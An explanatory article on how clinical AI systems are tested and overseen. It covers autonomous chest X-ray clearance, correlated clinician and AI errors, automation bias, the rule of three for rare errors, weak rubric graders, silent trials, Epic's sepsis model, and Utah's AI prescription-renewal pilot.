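The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal images, yet only one in 1,000 of its cleared images was abnormal, because hardly anyone in that group had anything wrong. The Danish software missed fewer than 1% of abnormal images, but 72% of the patients had an abnormality, so one in 13 of its cleared images was abnormal. A hospital that saw only the fourth column would think the Indian software much safer, but choosing it could do serious harm on a ward full of sick people. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports a smaller example from an emergency department,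 where software was right 99.7% of the time when it found no collapsed lung, although it missed one of only four cases.

The Moscow figure in the last column is probably too low. The review lists no false alarms among the 260,058 images that the software passed on for human review, which is implausible for products set to maximum sensitivity. If many of those images were normal, the 290 misses were a larger share of the abnormal ones. The review also gives the Danish software's coverage as 28%, but that is the share of normal X-rays it correctly cleared. Those made up only 7.8% of all X-rays in the original study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023).

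Radiologists miss abnormalities too. In the Danish study, their reports identified 72.3% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 99.1% for the AI, although the radiologists may have left out some findings because they were trivial. In a later Danish study, the AI could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of unremarkable X-rays with fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. But the AI's mistakes were more serious on average. The lead researcher, Louis Plesner, thought this was probably because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the AI does not.

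The Moscow misses support that explanation. For *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans* (Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy, 2025), two radiologists re-examined them alongside the patients' records. One 28-year-old had a fever, a productive cough and crackles in the right lung. The X-ray showed a shadow 10 cm across in the same place, but the software found nothing. In 198 of the 290 cases, the records contained information that might have changed the interpretation. In nine, the software had marked the abnormality on an earlier image.

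Some regulators already allow this kind of clearance. According to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026), Oxipit received the first European approval for software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself, and the Berlin company Vara received one for mammograms in September 2026. Vara's approval goes further than the Swedish mammography trial, in which a radiologist read even the scans with the lowest risk scores. In the UK, a person must still sign every report. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that identifies normal X-rays at two NHS trusts, but only as decision support. Smith and colleagues estimate that removing the X-rays the tool classifies as normal with the highest confidence would take 20% of films off the reporting list.

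### A second reader who misses the same cases

A hospital can also have both the AI and a clinician examine every case, hoping that each will catch what the other misses. Suppose the AI misses 20% of tumours and the clinician misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the AI also misses 20% of the tumours the clinician missed, so together they miss 2% of all tumours. If the AI misses every tumour the clinician missed, together they still miss 10%, and the AI adds nothing. The hospital therefore needs to know how often the AI fails on the cases its clinicians get wrong, which it can't learn from the AI's overall accuracy.

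Safety engineers have long known that it is risky to assume that failures are independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested 27 versions of the same program, each written separately. They ran each version on a million tests, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs are harder than others. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites this experiment and points to a parallel in breast screening, where tumours that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

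Some evidence favours pairing people with AI. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases, in which the models' errors differed more from the physicians' errors than from one another's. A clinician and a model may therefore catch each other's errors better than two models would, but their errors could still be correlated.

Amoei and colleagues propose that, before adopting a model, hospitals measure how often it and their clinicians get the same cases wrong. Clinicians record their diagnoses first. Staff then run the model on the same cases and count how often only the clinician was wrong, only the model was wrong, and both were wrong. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong in 8%, the model alone in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their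 errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), about half the example's 1.5%.

The paper suggests rejecting a model if the overlap is more than, for example, 1.2 times what independence would predict. If the confidence interval includes that limit, the hospital must check more cases or restrict the model's use. At the example's error rates, even a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis in that many cases, so most would have to pool their data or accept a looser limit. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind from a hospital's own cases, so nobody can say whether a typical clinician and model would both miss closer to 2% or 10% of the tumours in the earlier example.

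Overlap can also grow when the clinician and the model see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which a model gave its diagnoses either before or after the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included everything on the clinician's list 48% of the time when the model went second, compared with 3% when it went first.

### Whether clinicians catch the AI's mistakes

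People also tend to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2026 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave physicians written cases with a language model's advice, and for one group they planted errors in the advice on half of the cases. Amoei and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points among the physicians who got incorrect advice, although all of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The other group did better on the same cases, so the drop was largely due to the bad advice misleading physicians.

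Experienced radiologists catch more of the software's errors than inexperienced ones do, but not enough to be a reliable safeguard. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so a hospital that relied on its senior radiologists to catch the software's errors would still have missed more than half of them.

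Clinicians can also be biased against a model's advice. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study often left out a model's good suggestions. Clinicians therefore need to tell good advice from bad, since making them more suspicious of all advice could lead them to reject more good suggestions along with the bad ones.

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to calculate how accurate an AI system must be if nurses may follow its mistakes. In the simulation, the nurse's error rate is the probability of following the AI multiplied by the probability that the AI is wrong:

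Error = R × (1 − A)

A is the AI's accuracy and R is the nurse's reliance on it. R rises with A and the difficulty of the task, and falls with experience. The table gives the accuracy the AI would need to keep nurses' errors below two limits.

| Nurse and task | Errors below 10% | Errors below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No experience, complex task | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| Ten years' experience, complex task | 87.9% | 74.0% |
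| Ten years' experience, simple task | 80.6% | 53.9% |

One model is based on the assumption that new nurses follow about 91% of an AI system's recommendations. At that rate, a system that is right 80% of the time would lead them to make errors in about 18% of complex tasks, so their review would remove hardly any of its mistakes.

The research behind these figures did not involve nurses. Tajima estimated reliance from three experiments in which members of the public used software to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again, and assumed the effects of experience and difficulty. As Tajima acknowledges, the exact thresholds are therefore of little use to a hospital. Worryingly, though, people in one experiment relied on the software almost as much when it was no better than a coin toss as when it was fairly good. Their final answers matched the software's 64%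 of the time when it was 50% accurate and 66% of the time when it was 80% accurate.

In the simulation, the AI accuracy needed to keep new nurses' errors below 20% on complex tasks would fall from 77.9% to 51.6% if the nurses caught half of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise have followed. But the basic version assumes that nurses are always right when they ignore the AI. If experienced nurses were right only 70% of the time when they ignored it on simple tasks, even a perfectly accurate AI could not bring their errors on those tasks below 10%.

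### Loss of skill

People who work with AI may also get worse at the work they still do themselves. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, but in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after.

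The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be chance, but AI may not be the only cause. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and doctors may have used AI on different kinds of patients from those they examined without it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so doctors who had come to expect help may instead have looked less carefully. A missed adenoma is about as harmful to the patient in either case.

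Nash and colleagues have a similar worry about chest X-rays. If AI removes the normal films, radiologists will have a more tiring list and less practice at recognising a normal film, which can be harder than spotting disease. Trainees may never learn to recognise one well. In the example of the 1,000 cases, splitting the work gave an overall error rate of 2.6% when clinicians got 5% of the hard cases wrong and 4.6% when they got 10% wrong. A hospital's error rate could rise from the first figure towards the second without any change in the software.

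### What has been tried

Teaching clinicians about AI did not prevent automation bias in Qazi's trial. Another idea is cognitive forcing, or training doctors to stop and question their first impression. Amoei and colleagues report that it failed to reduce diagnostic errors in a 2014 trial of medical students. That trial did not involve AI advice, but it is a reason to doubt that telling people to think harder will work.

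Changing the order of work may be more promising. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians always record their own judgement before seeing the model's. If the model then runs without access to the clinician's answer, neither answer can be copied from the other, and any disagreement is a warning sign. They would send those cases to a second clinician who has seen neither answer. This makes sense, but a clinician still has to examine every case, which gives up most of the time that AI could save.

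A second AI system takes up less of clinicians' time. In Moscow, adding one reduced errors by 31.6%, according to Bazhin and colleagues, though it would also send more normal images to radiologists. Vasilev and colleagues estimate that it would lower the savings from automatic clearance only from 43.7% to 40.4% of costs. In their review, they also predict that two systems would eliminate all clinically significant errors, which is hard to reconcile with the 31.6% reduction in Moscow.

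Nash and colleagues suggest keeping radiologists in practice by randomly mixing some of the cleared X-rays back into their lists. This would also reveal some of the software's misses, which would otherwise go unnoticed because nobody reads the cleared X-rays. They do not report testing the idea.

Judging by the Moscow records, a simpler measure would be to keep patients with signs of respiratory illness out of the automatic queue. Of the 290 patients with significant misses, 161 had symptoms of a respiratory infection or abnormal breathing sounds. Bazhin and colleagues point out that these patients should have been sent for a diagnostic examination instead of routine screening. If clinics had kept them out of the queue, a radiologist would have read more than half of the X-rays on which the software made a serious mistake.

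## How to show that serious errors are rare

The Moscow X-ray trial could measure an error rate of 0.05% because the software sorted more than half a million images. Developers usually test on far fewer cases, and even a test without a single error leaves room for many. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent cases contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test:

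(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

When a test finds no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about three divided by the number of cases tested, which statisticians call the rule of three. If an AI scribe writes 3,000 test notes without a serious error, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At 100 million visits a year, roughly the volume on Abridge's platform, that rate would produce 100,000 notes with serious errors.

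| Test notes, all free of serious errors | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad notes this allows in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But to rule out a rate above one bad note in 100,000, a developer has to check 300,000 notes and find no errors. If a clinician needs ten minutes per note, that takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A single error in the sample raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer then needs over 50% more notes.

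For a small group of patients, the bound is much looser. If 30 of the 3,000 notes come from children's heart clinics, nearly 10% of the notes from those clinics could be bad. Updates weaken the evidence too, because the old results come from software that nobody uses any more. Lee told Latent Space that Abridge has moved its customers to monthly releases. Checking 300,000 notes for every release would take about 300 clinicians working full time.

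### Why testing cannot prove extreme reliability

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI scribes. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published a paper on aircraft control software, where the target may be less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They rejected two shortcuts that would avoid testing for that long. One extrapolates from how quickly faults disappear during debugging. The other runs several separately written programs and assumes that they fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment had already made doubtful.

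In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They argued that someone with no prior opinion about a system, who has watched it run for a while without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, a hospital that has seen 3,000 clean notes and knows nothing else should put the chance of a bad one in the next 3,000 at about even. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a developer's track record or good working methods could add enough confidence for systems that must almost never fail.

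Most medical products don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. The trial of the first autonomous eye test needed only 900 patients to estimate how often it missed disease, because the misses were common. Testing is weakest for errors that are both serious and rare, which are the ones Lee has most reason to fear.

For some serious errors, design is better evidence of rarity than testing. A programmer can write a fixed rule that compares every recommended drug with the patient's listed allergies, and a colleague can inspect that rule line by line. Nobody can inspect a large language model that way. The rule still fails if the allergy is missing from the record, so the hospital has to test separately whether its records list patients' allergies.

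### Abridge's tests before release

Abridge starts with de-identified recordings of patient visits, and its own clinicians read the first outputs. The company then compares language models' judgments with clinicians' annotations before using those models to judge many more outputs, and it brings in outside evaluators when the stakes are high, Lee told Latent Space. According to Abridge's *Innovation at the Speed of Trust* (2026), outside auditors review hundreds of additional examples when the company updates its models for particular specialties.

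Clinicians also compare notes from the old and new systems side by side without knowing which is which. Oberst, Liang and Lipton explain in *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* that Abridge uses a statistical test that stays valid however often somebody looks at the results. Abridge can therefore stop the comparison early when one version is clearly better. With an ordinary test, a developer who checks every day and stops at the first significant result will often mistake chance for an improvement.

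Asking reviewers which of two versions they prefer is a sound way to choose between them, but it doesn't measure how often either makes a serious mistake. Both might leave out the same symptom, and the reviewers could still prefer one for its clearer writing.

Abridge has published a figure closer to an error rate for its decision-support tool. *How We Evaluate Clinical Decision Support for Enterprise Readiness* (2026) reports a score of 99.5% on more than 1,000 cases that test for dangerous errors, such as a wrong drug or a missed critical diagnosis. Five failures in 1,000 cases would put the upper bound on the true failure rate at about 1%. Abridge attributes most of the failures to limitations in the medical sources the tool searches. That may be true, but such errors could still harm patients.

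Clinicians review the cases that the test flags. A dangerous answer that the test doesn't flag would presumably count as a success, so the accuracy of the 99.5% figure depends on how reliably the test flags dangerous answers.

### Errors that rubrics miss

The rule of three assumes that the grader recognises every serious error. If the grader detects only a share d of them, the upper bound on the serious-error rate after a clean test of n notes is 3/(d × n). A grader that catches half of the errors therefore needs 6,000 clean notes to establish the same bound as a perfect grader with 3,000.

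In September 2026, Farrow, Li and colleagues at Oxford published *When Rubrics Fail*, a test of grading with rubrics, the lists of criteria that HealthBench and similar benchmarks use to score answers. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert a single error into each, leaving the rest unchanged. There were 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed reasons not to give a drug, and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. The same grader then scored the original and altered answers against the same rubric.

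On all three benchmarks the researchers used, the original answer and the version with an error most often tied. In one example, the rubric gave indistinguishable scores to a safe instruction and a version with a hundredfold dose error. HealthBench separated the versions best, with a discrimination score of 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. Because each tie counts as half a win, the original answer won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional did little better than chance. It has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench, so its rubrics are less likely to mention the fact that the error changed.

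Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, examined 117 pairs, and 80% of their verdicts were that the planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous about wrong doses and wrong numerical cut-offs, which the rubrics were especially bad at detecting. A physician writing a rubric can include a check for whether the reply recommends paracetamol, but can hardly list every number that might be wrong.

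Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the grader which types of error to look for caught 91% of fabricated evidence, but the grader also flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly ones published after its training data ended. The second remedy, searching for evidence on each claim in an answer, caught about 78% of the planted errors in 380 pairs that had tied, but it also flagged something in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been right, since nobody had verified o3's answers first.

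Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes, so these rates do not apply directly to any product. They still matter for Abridge, which scores its decision-support tool against physicians' rubrics and searches separately for dangerous errors. That search is sensible, and the company should also publish how many planted errors the search detects.

Notes pose a related difficulty. In *Inside 847 Production Clinical AI Notes*, Fox (2026) argues that a faithful note must record the decision that doctor and patient finally agreed on, so finding each statement somewhere in the transcript is not enough. If they discuss 10 mg and settle on 5 mg, a judge that looks only for matching words will accept either dose. Fox works for Composo, an AI evaluation company, and so has an interest in the problem, but the point is easy to check on any recording.

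### Silent trials

Offline tests use selected cases, so they can miss faults caused by, for example, an unfamiliar scanner or a laboratory that reports in different units. A silent trial exposes such faults by running the software on every patient who arrives, without affecting their care. In 2022 Jethro Kwong and colleagues described a model for a kidney condition in children that did well on stored ultrasound scans at a Toronto hospital, then performed no better than chance when the hospital first ran it silently on new patients.

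A silent trial puts patients at little risk, so a hospital can run it long enough to collect thousands of cases. The hospital still has to find out what was really wrong with each patient, including those whom both the doctors and the software classified as healthy. It also needs a plan in case the software detects something urgent that the doctors missed.

The main limitation of a silent trial is that nobody acts on the output, so it cannot show whether clinicians would follow bad advice or ignore good advice. Silent trials also work poorly for chatbots, whose later answers depend on the patient's replies.

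### The Epic sepsis model

If a developer runs a silent trial at a hospital that helped build the system, the result may not hold elsewhere. The best-known warning is a model from Epic, a leading supplier of electronic health records, that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone outside the company had published a large test.

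In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model, covering 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported discrimination (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong's team found 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552), although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

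Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022. The company changed the definition of sepsis, made the model depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. The dependence on antibiotic orders had been a serious fault, because a model that relies on evidence of treatment can look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

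Another Michigan team, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, reported in 2024 that Epic's model had a discrimination of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, so an offline test that ignored timing would have made it look excellent. Discrimination fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

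Outside validation can therefore expose a misleading score, but it tests one version at particular hospitals. Training the model locally may make it more accurate at each site. But a good result in Michigan is then weaker evidence about the version running in Texas, so each hospital has to do more of the testing itself.

### What changes when people use the system

Only a trial with real users can show what people do with a system's advice, and such trials are scarce. Abridge, which helps customers run them, cites a count in which 19 of 4,609 published studies of language models in clinical medicine were prospective randomised trials.

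In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use at home.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%. The users did no better than the control group on either question.

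The chatbot could give the right answer, but people left out important details or did not recognise that answer among several suggestions. Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, it told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The more lasting lesson comes from a test in which Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients. These simulated conversations did not predict how badly real people would do. A developer that tests a new chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore fail to foresee how badly real patients would do with it.

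The results look better with trained users. In July 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Their tool, AI Consult, ran GPT-4o in the background while clinicians filled in the patient's record. It showed green for no concerns, yellow for advice that clinicians could choose to read, and red for a possible safety problem. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool, and independent physicians rated 5,666 of the visits.

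Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year across all of Penda's clinics. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the clinicians were treating real patients and were free to ignore the advice. But OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study. The raters also judged visits from the written record, and the tool prompted clinicians to document more, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

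The evidence that patients recovered better is less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The health organisation PATH set up a separate randomised trial to measure patient outcomes.

Even a trial of this size provides little evidence about very rare harms. About half of the 39,849 visits involved the tool. If the tool caused a disaster in one visit in 10,000, the researchers would expect to see about two disasters but could easily see none.

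### Utah's review quotas

A developer can also limit the damage from undiscovered errors by expanding a system's use or autonomy in stages. Abridge releases a new version first to trained early adopters who know to edit carefully, then to randomly chosen groups of clinicians, and finally to everyone. Utah uses stages to reduce doctors' control over Doctronic's prescription renewals. Physicians review a set number of renewals, first before and then after they go to the pharmacy. After that, the software works alone unless its rules require it to involve a clinician.

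Accounts of the quotas differ. Healthesystems describes the first 250 patients and the next 1,000. Fortune (2026) reports a quota of 250 renewals for each category of medicine, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also describes separate quotas. Separate quotas are much safer because, under a single quota, physicians might see only ten renewals of heart failure drugs, and software that gets a quarter of such renewals wrong would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right.

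With no failures, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first quota and 0.24%, or about 1 in 400, after both. That may be good enough for a drug that does little harm if a patient takes it for another month, but it is a weak basis for removing the doctor when a drug can be dangerous without regular blood tests.

In April 2026, Utah's medical board called on the state to suspend the pilot. The Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). This was a reasonable defence of the first stage, but it doesn't show whether the later stages would be safe. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) called the state's approach a flawed playbook.

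Doctronic has since reported figures to the state for January to September. Nonalgorithmic reports 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, or at most 26%. That is far below the 72% that the software recommended for renewal in the early results. The two percentages probably have different denominators, since a request can end before the software makes a recommendation.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. If physicians reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, such cases made up more than 2%. A physician's objection does not prove that a renewal would have hurt the patient, and the company reports no adverse events. But 600 renewals without a known injury are still consistent with an injury rate of one in 200, and an injury may take months to appear or never be reported to the company.

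Doctronic has publicised 97% agreement with doctors, compared with the 91% in the early results. Both figures come from the company, and agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. If physicians saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, automation bias could have raised the agreement rate. The state is now checking the results with ten volunteer clinicians. Their review would be more convincing if they decided each case before seeing the software's recommendation.

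The reviewers also need information that the software lacks. A commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* pointed out that public documents do not show that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results or doctor's notes. Some of the drugs on its list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests. If a patient's latest result means the dose should be lowered, but neither the AI nor the reviewer has that result, they will agree to renew the wrong dose.

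The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to health records, and compared the benefits of access with the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair for a single renewal, since a busy doctor may sign without opening the record. Over several renewals, though, the patient may go without an appointment at which somebody would have noticed a change. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients' histories have often changed when they come back after six months.

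In October 2026, Utah extended the approach with pilots in acne care and postpartum physical therapy and added outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Legion, Nolla and August AI as the other companies with pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

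The acne pilot allows AI to issue first prescriptions, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* forbids Doctronic's AI from issuing first prescriptions, prescribing controlled drugs or changing treatment plans. A first prescription requires a diagnosis, so good results with renewals would be little reason to relax the review of first prescriptions.

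### Monitoring after release

Once a product is in wide use, its developer has enough cases to see rare errors. At 100 million visits a year, an error that affects one note in 1,000 appears about 270 times a day. Abridge's language-model judges score thousands of notes every day, so within a few months they can cover more than the 300,000 notes that would take a clinician 25 years to review. But these judges may miss many of the errors, and scoring more notes does not correct for that.

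Abridge also records star ratings and how much doctors edit each draft. A sudden increase in editing is a useful warning sign, but a steady low level is harder to interpret because it could mean the drafts are good or that doctors have stopped reading them carefully. Neither edits nor ratings will reveal an omission that the doctor also overlooked.

Written comments can uncover problems that nobody had thought to measure. Oberst and colleagues give the example of a visit with a parent and a baby, where the software must work out that the person speaking is not the patient. In another example, the patient misstates a diagnosis and the doctor corrects it, and the note must record the correction. Abridge can turn each comment into a new test, but by then the error has already appeared in a patient's draft note, and perhaps in their permanent record.

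### Morbidity and mortality conferences for AI

Monitoring can show that errors have increased without explaining any of them. Hospitals already study single failures at morbidity and mortality conferences, where staff reconstruct a case that went badly and look for ways to prevent a repeat. They try not to blame individuals, because people who expect punishment will hide their mistakes.

Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose similar conferences for clinical AI, covering near misses as well as injuries. Somebody reports the event, and staff record what the AI received and produced, what a safe output would have been and what the clinician did. They then preserve the evidence, including the model's version and logs. This is more urgent than in surgery because the vendor may update the software before anyone can reproduce the fault. A group of clinicians,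 safety staff and technical experts reviews the case and assigns each correction to a named person.

The group classifies each case by what exposed the weakness, how the error arose, how it affected care and what should change. One of the paper's examples concerns methotrexate, which patients with some chronic conditions take once a week and which can kill if taken daily. The patient's medication history is incomplete, and the AI relies on the label of a bottle from elsewhere, which says "daily". Mui and colleagues recommend a fixed check on how often the patient takes methotrexate, a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills and a warning when the outside records are incomplete. A review that found only that the model was wrong might lead to nothing more than a request for a better model.

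Such a check would stop this error even if the model never improved, so incident review usefully complements testing. However, incident review cannot establish how common an error is, because it covers only the cases that somebody noticed and reported. The evidence for the proposal is also thin. The paper applies it to five illustrative cases, and the two clinicians who classified them, apparently two of the paper's authors, agreed on all 20 classifications. Nobody has yet tested whether hospitals that hold these conferences have fewer AI errors.

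The framework also leaves out patients who use consumer chatbots on their own. If a chatbot tells someone with bleeding around the brain to lie down in a dark room, there may be no clinician to report the error and no hospital to hold the conference.

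## Whether healthcare really holds developers to a higher standard

Lee's second premise is that developers cannot release a healthcare product until it is more reliable than software for other fields. This is true only if somebody keeps unreliable products away from patients. The FDA can refuse to authorise them, courts can award damages to people they injure, hospitals can decline to buy them, and clinicians can choose not to use them. These four pressures each affect some products, but they all have large gaps, and some of the most widely used health AI avoids nearly all of these pressures.

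### Device regulation

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is usually a medical device, and unless the risk is low, its maker needs the FDA's permission to sell it. That gives the maker a strong reason to produce evidence. Consistent with Lee's premise, the first autonomous eye test reached the market only after a trial with performance targets fixed in advance.

Most AI devices take an easier route, known as 510(k) clearance. The maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often without a clinical trial. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford published a review of 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised since 2015. For 126 devices, the public summaries described only retrospective tests, which use data already collected. For 93, the summaries did not mention testing at more than one site.

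How strict the comparison is depends on the predicate. In 2023 Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced the predicates of AI devices and found that more than a third of the devices descended from ones without AI. But comparison with a well-tested device can keep the standard high. The maker of the second autonomous eye test had to compare its product with the first, and it ran its own trial.

Some AI devices still reach the market with faults. In a 2025 study of 950 devices, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues found that makers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalls involved devices without reported clinical validation. A recall can concern a minor fault, but recalls this early suggest that better testing would have found some of the problems before release.

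The FDA's process has also rarely applied to the kind of AI Lee was talking about. MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. If so, Abridge did not have to satisfy the FDA before selling software that writes notes and answers clinical questions.

### Malpractice and product liability

Lawsuits are supposed to make carelessness expensive. An injured patient can sue a clinician for malpractice if the care fell below what a competent colleague would have provided, or sue a manufacturer if a defective product or a missing warning caused the injury.

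There is little evidence that the threat of malpractice suits improves care. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues published a review of 37 studies, most of which found no link between malpractice risk and quality of care. Software makers might respond more strongly than doctors to the threat of suits, since one fault can injure patients at hundreds of hospitals, but there are few cases to learn from. In 2024 Mello and Neel Guha reported finding only 51 court decisions on injuries involving software of any kind.

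Malpractice law also puts the pressure on the clinician, who usually can't fix the software. *The Hard Part of AI Is Not the Algorithm* (Beger, 2026) describes an experiment with simulated jurors. When an AI system had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% sided with the patient in a case of bleeding in the brain, and 78.7% in a case of lung cancer. When the AI had missed the abnormality too, the figures were 50.0% and 63.5%, according to the original study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues.

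A radiologist who knows this has a reason to act on every flag, including the false ones. The developer has little reason to reduce false alarms, and may look better in court if its software flags more. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for their tools' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

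Developers currently have several legal defences. Their contracts can limit what they owe a hospital, and they can argue that they adequately warned the doctor and that the doctor was responsible for protecting the patient. Under two US Supreme Court decisions, the FDA's strictest form of approval also blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker, but 510(k) clearance, an easier route to market, generally does not.

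Consumer protection law has been more direct in at least one case. Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarised hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy claims were probably false. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures. By the rule of three, the company would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support its claim. However, a vendor can avoid this kind of case by not advertising an error rate.

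### What hospitals check before they buy

Hospital purchasing should put the most pressure on a company like Abridge. A health system can test a product on its own patients, set conditions in the contract and cancel if it disappoints. Hospitals do turn products down. Angus, Khera and colleagues find that clinical AI has spread slowly outside imaging and electronic health records (*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, a 2025 report from a summit organised by the medical journal *JAMA*). They think the main reason is that health systems doubt it is worth the cost of the licence, training, maintenance and monitoring.

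Many hospitals also test what they buy. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 61% of those using predictive models had checked accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. In a government analysis of the 2024 survey, the figures were about 82% and 74%. The two analyses may have counted different answers, and neither shows how thorough the checks were.

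Auditing two AI models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took 115 hours of work spread over eight to ten months, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. At that rate, a hospital with 50 models would need about 2,900 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's time. A large academic hospital can afford that, but a small rural one may have nobody who knows how to do it. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

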